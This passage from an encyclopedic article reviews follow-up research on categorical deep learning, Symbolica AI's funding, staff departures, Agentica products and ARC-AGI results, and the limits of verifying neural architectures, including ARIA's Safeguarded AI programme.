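Jules Hedges proposed a different extension in a March 2024 post for CyberCat Institute. Architectures would have "invariant preferences", meaning that they would provably act to bring about or avoid certain states of the world whatever they learned. The structure would probably be coalgebraic, because preferences concern a network's output. Hedges presented this as an unfunded research project and noted that the guarantee can be no better than the agent's internal model of the world, because the agent acts on that model.

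The survey *Towards a Categorical Foundation of Deep Learning* (2024) treats geometric deep learning as the theory's main precursor. The position paper generalises it by replacing equivariant maps with homomorphisms of algebras or coalgebras. Nye (2025), in *Categorical Construction of Logically Verifiable Neural Architectures*, is more critical, calling categorical deep learning "fundamentally descriptive rather than prescriptive". Nye's alternative keeps Para but replaces symmetries with the laws of logic, and turns each logical operation into a smooth function. "And", for example, becomes σ(β(x + y − 1.5)), where σ maps any number into the range from 0 to 1 and β controls how sharp the function is. With β = 10, "1 and 1" gives about 0.993 and "1 and 0" about 0.007. Nye claims in the abstract that the construction makes logical violations "mathematically impossible", but the functions match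 true logic only in the limit as β tends to infinity. Nye leaves practical implementation to future work.

Other follow-up work proves what such networks could represent in principle. Mašulović (2026), in *Coalgebras for categorical deep learning*, recasts a group action as a coalgebra, which sends each data point to the collection of all its transformed versions. Mašulović proves that, for a broad class of symmetries, equivariant networks with one hidden layer can approximate continuous equivariant functions. *Categorical Equivariant Deep Learning* (2025) proves approximation theorems for networks that respect the arrows of a category, whether or not those arrows are reversible. It uses functors instead of monads, and Gavranović and colleagues note that such a functorial definition agrees with theirs when the operations act like a group but need not be reversible. *Foundations of Equivariant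 Deep Learning* (2026) reviews experimental applications of these category-equivariant networks. These applications are at most indirect evidence for the position paper, because they don't test its account of weight tying.

No published work seems to have used Theorem G.10 to derive a new architecture and then tested it. *Functorial Neural Architectures from Higher Inductive Types* (Sargsyan, 2026) comes closest. It builds on Para and cites categorical deep learning as a foundation, but derives its networks from a description of a space by its loops and the relations between them. Given a word, the network must draw the path that the word describes. On two circles that touch at a point, "ab" means going once round circle a and then once round circle b. The network has a separate small component for each letter and joins their outputs end to end, so the path for a long word always consists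 of the paths for its letters.

Sargsyan trained the networks on words of up to two letters and tested them on words of up to ten. On ten-letter words, the new network's average error per letter was 0.054, compared with 0.297 for a recurrent network and 0.537 for a transformer. The new network put every segment on the correct circle, while the transformer did so for 14% of segments and the recurrent network for 11%. On a torus (the surface of a ring doughnut), the best new network had an error of 0.77, compared with 1.54 for the best conventional one. Sargsyan also tested a Klein bottle, a surface where going round one loop reverses the direction of the other. Adding a component that learns this relation cut the error from 1.52 to 0.82 on words where the reversal matters, but barely changed it on other words.

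These tests are small and synthetic, and the results are averaged over three training runs. The winning network's advantage is not surprising, because the correct path in each test is close to a chain of separate pieces and the network produces exactly such chains. The results support the idea that the right built-in structure helps a network handle inputs longer than those it was trained on. But the losing recurrent network also updates its state by a fold, the position paper's main example of an algebra beyond symmetry. An algebraic structure alone was therefore not enough. Sargsyan could choose a better one because the rule for combining the pieces was known in advance, and nobody has a comparable rule for language or images.

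## Symbolica's record and the judgement of other researchers

Symbolica AI set out to build structure of this kind into networks for text and computer code. It is unrelated to the computer-algebra program of the same name. The company's founder, George Morgan, had spent four years at Tesla, where he was a senior engineer on Autopilot, its driver-assistance system. Goldman (2024), in *Vinod Khosla is betting on a former Tesla autopilot engineer who quit*, reports that Morgan fell out with Elon Musk and Tesla's head of AI, Andrej Karpathy, over their reliance on ever bigger models and more data. Morgan wanted models designed to reason by rules. He left in 2022 and founded Symbolica, and the venture capitalist Vinod Khosla, an early investor in OpenAI, invested $2 million in seed funding.

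### What the investors paid for

Accounts differ on what the seed money was for. Goldman writes that Khosla wanted Morgan to show that category theory could make AI models reason, and quotes Khosla as saying "He delivered that, very credibly". The mathematician Baez (2024) repeated this version in *Machine Learning Jobs for Category Theorists* on 10 April. The next day Gavranović and Paul Lessard, Symbolica's research leads, corrected it in a comment under the post. They wrote that the seed money was for work on symbolic reasoning, and that the first plan was to make learning more efficient by hypergraph rewriting. A hypergraph is a network in which one link can join more than two points, and rewriting means repeatedly replacing one pattern in it with another. That approach proved "unviable", and Symbolica turned to categorical deep learning about five months before the comment, when Gavranović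 had just finished the thesis.

In Goldman's account, category theory passed a first test and then earned a larger investment. In the researchers' account, the first test was of a different idea, which failed, and the theory had only a few months of work behind it when the larger investment came. The researchers' account is more believable because it fits the date of the thesis and includes an admission of failure. Baez also explained to a puzzled reader that what Morgan had "delivered" was a written plan for using category theory. Gavranović and Lessard say investors were also impressed by a text model that, unlike GPT-style models, did not work through text in sequence. Symbolica's engineers had developed it independently of the theory.

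Symbolica announced the new round, led by Khosla Ventures, on 9 April 2024. Tong's Reuters report is titled *Symbolica raises $31 million to develop AI systems to compete with OpenAI*, but other reports give the amount as $33 million, which according to VentureBeat includes the seed money. Khosla told Goldman that he did not understand the position paper, but that an idea must be important if very clever people gravitate to it. VentureBeat wrote that AI researchers were increasingly validating Symbolica's approach, but its only example was the paper Symbolica had co-written.

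### The break with the category theorists

Baez (2025), in *Category Theorists in AI*, calls what happened next a "cautionary tale". At Gavranović and Lessard's suggestion, Morgan hired more category theorists, including Neil Ghani and Dominic Verity, but he still wanted to pursue hypergraphs. Baez writes that after continued disagreements, Morgan fired some of the theorists and another resigned. Baez doesn't name them, and says that nondisclosure agreements stop them from discussing what happened in public. He also names no source, doesn't give Morgan's side, and counts many category theorists in AI as friends. He draws the moral that people whose idea brings in the money may have no control over the company that receives it.

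The three researchers who led the programme behind the 2024 round have since left Symbolica. Gavranović works at the Glasgow Lab for AI Verification (GLAIVE), a non-profit company. According to Baez, its staff in February 2025 also included Ghani and Jules Hedges. Lessard stayed at Symbolica until October 2025 and is now a research fellow at Monash University in Australia and a senior mathematician at the company Sirius Beta. John Wilmes is at GitHub.

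### Promises and products

In April 2024, Morgan told Goldman that Symbolica would build "an entire class of models that outperform the transformer" and that he was "exceedingly confident" of success. The same month, in Semafor's *Early OpenAI investor bets on alternative Sam Altman's approach to AI* (2024), he said Symbolica's business would be to build each customer an architecture that met the customer's stated constraints. The Semafor reporter had not seen the technology.

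| Promise in April 2024 | Reported by | Released by August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Models that outperform the transformer | Goldman | No model of Symbolica's own |
| Smaller models that need less data and computing power | VentureBeat | Software that makes other companies' large models score higher, sometimes at greater cost |
| Architectures made to each customer's constraints | Semafor | None announced |
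| Reliable models that don't hallucinate | Semafor | A check that an agent's answer is the right type of data |
| A coding assistant in early 2025 | Tong | A toolkit for programmers (December 2025) and an app for building agents (March 2026) |

Both products are called Agentica. They run AI agents, which are language models that carry out tasks using software tools. Symbolica's *Beyond Code Mode* (2025) explains the toolkit. An agent usually calls a tool by filling in a fixed form, but an Agentica agent writes code in a session that keeps its results from one step to the next. The programmer gives the agent some objects to work with, such as a customer database, and says what type of answer it must return. The agent can inspect the objects, store what it finds and start other agents to do part of the work. If the programmer asks for a customer record, the software won't let the agent finish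 until it returns one or reports an error.

The language models come from other companies. The app's launch announcement, Symbolica's *Introducing Agentica* (2026), refers to "the latest off-the-shelf models". The company's home page, *Intelligence, Redefined*, links Agentica to category theory by saying that it uses "types and composition", two of the theory's building blocks. Most modern programming languages are also built on these. *Beyond Code Mode* describes the way an agent discovers new objects as "simply how object-oriented programming already works". Agentica does not change the layers or weights of the underlying network, so it does not use the position paper's account of either.

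In August 2026 Symbolica still described "our category-theoretic architectures" in the present tense on its home page and offered "provable invariants of model behavior under all conditions". It also said there that a general reasoning engine would need several fundamental breakthroughs. Symbolica had announced no such architecture on its blog by April 2026, and the earliest post there was about the Agentica toolkit.

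Symbolica has delivered little of what it promised, but its record is a poor test of categorical deep learning. If Baez is right that Morgan never fully believed in the theory, the company may have given up on it for reasons unrelated to its merits. Symbolica has not published any failed experiments that would settle the question.

### The ARC scores

Symbolica's best-known results are on the ARC-AGI benchmarks. In ARC-AGI-2, a solver sees a few pairs of grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. Symbolica's *SotA ARC-AGI-2 Results with REPL Agents* (2026) reports that on the public evaluation set, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored 79.03% by itself and 85.28% with Agentica, while the cost per puzzle rose from $3.81 to $6.94. Agentica raised the older Opus 4.5's score on the same set from 28.15% to 49.58%, and its cost per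 puzzle from $1.37 to $10.40. In both cases Agentica closed about 30% of the gap to a perfect score. Symbolica attributes the approach to agents that write code and to recursive language models, an existing technique in which a model passes parts of a problem to further model calls.

ARC-AGI-3 consists of small games without instructions, so players have to discover the rules and the goal. They score higher by finishing levels in fewer actions. Symbolica's *From 0% to 36% on Day 1 of ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports an unverified 36.08% on the public evaluation set, again with Opus 4.6. The agent passed 113 of 182 levels and finished 7 of 25 games, for $1,005. According to the post, Opus 4.6 without Agentica scored 0.25% and cost $8,900. Symbolica doesn't mention category theory in the post or report a score on the semi-private set, which the benchmark's organisers use for their own tests.

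The result looked remarkable at first. That spring, ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reported that the two models scored 0.43% and 0.18% on the semi-private set. But *100% on the ARC-AGI-3 public set* (Bedi, 2026) reported that an agent running on GPT-5.6 had won every level of every public game by 25 August 2026. In September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that the model scored 62.7% on the semi-private set when it could carry forward only its own notes, and 99.9% when the software also preserved its reasoning between requests.

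Scores on the two sets are not directly comparable, because developers can study the public games and adjust their agents to them. The rise from 62.7% to 99.9%, however, was on a single set and came with a change in how the software handled the model's memory. The two runs also used different reasoning settings, but the second method scored above 98% at the first run's setting too. Agentica likewise gives a model a workspace that persists between steps, which is a more likely source of the 36.08% than anything in the theory of algebras and parametric maps. To show that the theory contributed, Symbolica would need to compare Agentica with a similar workspace designed without the theory.

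ARC Prize also found that GPT-6 Astra described unfamiliar games as compact sets of logical rules and invented its own shorthand for tracking them. Morgan had argued that models would need a different architecture to reason in this structured way. A general-purpose model can evidently learn to do it, although a purpose-built one might do it more cheaply.

### Arguments for and against the approach

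Some category theorists worried about hype. Morgan Rogers, responding on the Category Theory Zulip to Khosla's remark about not understanding the paper, hoped the subject would not end up "beached by a tech hype tide". Gavranović called this "a justified concern" and said he was trying to keep the company grounded. Baez wrote in April 2024 that he was more worried about what would happen if the technology worked. When a reader asked him in June 2025 which concrete machine-learning problems categories were solving, he replied that category theory was better at abstract ones.

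Gavranović's case for the approach is about generalisation. A wide enough network can approximate any function, but he pictures it doing so by fitting many small blocks under the curve, one for each stretch of data. Where there is no data, nothing ensures that the fit is right. He argues that transformers handle recursive procedures in much the same way, learning to carry them out for ten or perhaps twenty steps and failing beyond that. He and Lessard discussed such failures in the Machine Learning Street Talk podcast episode *Making deep learning perform real algorithms with Category Theory* (2025), with their co-authors Andrew Dudzik and Petar Veličković and with Taco Cohen, who did not work on the position paper. The episode's description attributes ChatGPT's inability to add large numbers reliably to its architecture.

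The weakness is real, but it has a simpler remedy. A language model that can write and run a line of Python can add numbers of any length correctly, whatever its architecture. Agentica works this way, so Symbolica's own product weakens one of the main arguments for the research programme that the company raised money to pursue. The argument still applies to tasks where nobody can write the program, but those are also the tasks where it is hardest to say what structure the network should have.

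Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, had taken the opposing view in a podcast that Semafor quotes. He had no doubt that transformers could reach general intelligence, and thought the useful question about another architecture was how much computing power it would save. That saving could be measured, but Symbolica has not published such a measurement.

In the LessWrong discussion *Any thoughts on Symbolica?*, one commenter bet against the company's commercial success because of the "bitter lesson", the computer scientist Richard Sutton's observation that general methods able to exploit more computing power have repeatedly beaten methods that build in human knowledge. Another commenter answered that the lesson favours learning and search, and that Symbolica's models would learn, so they could succeed as long as they improved with more computing power. That reply is correct about learning,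 but nobody outside the company has been able to check whether the models improve in this way. A narrower objection was that structured methods might suit writing code and proving theorems, but have a poor record on tasks such as classification when the boundaries between classes are messy.

### What verifying an architecture could guarantee

The person who opened the LessWrong discussion also asked whether Symbolica's work would make AI safer or mainly make it more capable without a matching gain in interpretability. The replies were mostly about commercial prospects. Symbolica claimed that its models would be verifiable, and Morgan told VentureBeat that governments could use the company's formal descriptions to regulate AI.

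A proof about an architecture holds for every possible setting of the weights. For example, the two-pixel layer with weights [[k, l], [l, k]] stays equivariant whatever values k and l take during training. This is a strong guarantee because it also covers inputs that nobody has tested. But most of what people want to know about a trained model depends on its particular weights.

Suppose a network sets a robot's speed, in metres per second, to max(0, w·d − 2), where d is the distance in metres to the nearest obstacle and w is a learned weight. The architecture guarantees that the speed is never negative. The safety rule is that the speed must not exceed 5 within 10 metres of an obstacle. If training gives w = 0.6, the highest speed in that range is 0.6 × 10 − 2 = 4, and the robot obeys the rule. If training gives w = 0.8, the highest speed is 6 and the robot breaks it. Both robots have the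 same architecture, so only a check of the trained weights can show which one obeys the rule.

Researchers can do such checks. *Developing programming language support for end-to-end verification of neural AI agents* (Daggitt, 2025) describes a decade of impressive progress on verifying small and medium-sized networks against simple linear rules like this one. Daggitt's tool, Vehicle, lets a user write the rule once, use it to guide training and then check whether the trained network obeys it. Daggitt adds that applying these methods in practice has been harder than expected. Today's large language models are also far bigger than these small and medium-sized networks.

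An engineer could instead change the architecture to cap the speed at 5 whenever d is 10 or less. The rule would then hold for every w, with no need for a later check. This is the most promising form of Symbolica's idea, and Gavranović is still pursuing something like it. Posting as bgavran (2026), he described work at GLAIVE on training a network to generate a "dependent pair" that is correct by construction. In a dependent pair, the type of the second item depends on the first, as with a number n and a list of exactly n entries. Such a type can require a sorting program's output to be a rearrangement of its input in ascending order, which rules out a program that always returns an empty list.

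But the robot's cap only works if d is right. In a real vehicle, another network may estimate d from a camera image, and if the estimate is 50 metres when a child is 5 metres away, the robot will stay within its cap and still hit the child. To rule that out, someone would need a formal definition of which images contain a child, and nobody has one. The promise to eliminate hallucination has the same problem, since an architecture can't guarantee true outputs unless someone first defines truth in terms of the network's inputs and outputs.

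Code and mathematics are the best candidates for such guarantees, because correctness in these fields can often be specified exactly. Symbolica's job advertisement *Senior Category Theory Scientist* (April 2024) named code synthesis and theorem proving as the company's target problems. But a separate program can check each finished proof or piece of code, whichever model wrote it. Building the guarantee into the architecture might reduce failed attempts, but users don't need it to trust the result.

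### The link to Safeguarded AI

ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme, which David Dalrymple directs, also checks the result. *Safeguarded AI (Part 2)* (2025), a post on Baez's blog Azimuth, explains that the programme aims to specify jobs for an AI and verify that it has done them correctly, not to build the AI. People write a specification and a mathematical model of the surroundings, and a proof certificate shows that the AI's design meets the specification within that model. The method doesn't require a categorical architecture, and its guarantee is only as good as the specification and the model.

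The documented links with the Strathclyde work are modest. ARIA lists an active project on logic for verified machine learning, led by Ekaterina Komendantskaya and Strathclyde's Robert Atkey. It lists two other projects as closed: Fabio Zanasi's on string diagrams for probabilistic processes, and a GLAIVE project, led by Jade Master and Zans Mihejevs, to design a programming language for category theory. Baez's 2025 list of the programme's category-theory projects includes two more GLAIVE researchers on that team. Ghani, Hedges and Gavranović do not appear in either list as members of a funded project.

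In November 2025 Azimuth reported that Dalrymple had cut all but a few of the theory teams off from the main project and left those he cut off free to work on whatever they liked. ARIA has also cancelled a strand that would have given a non-profit £18 million to develop the programme's machine-learning capabilities. Category theory remains central to the software for writing specifications and to the theory of how smaller parts combine into large systems.
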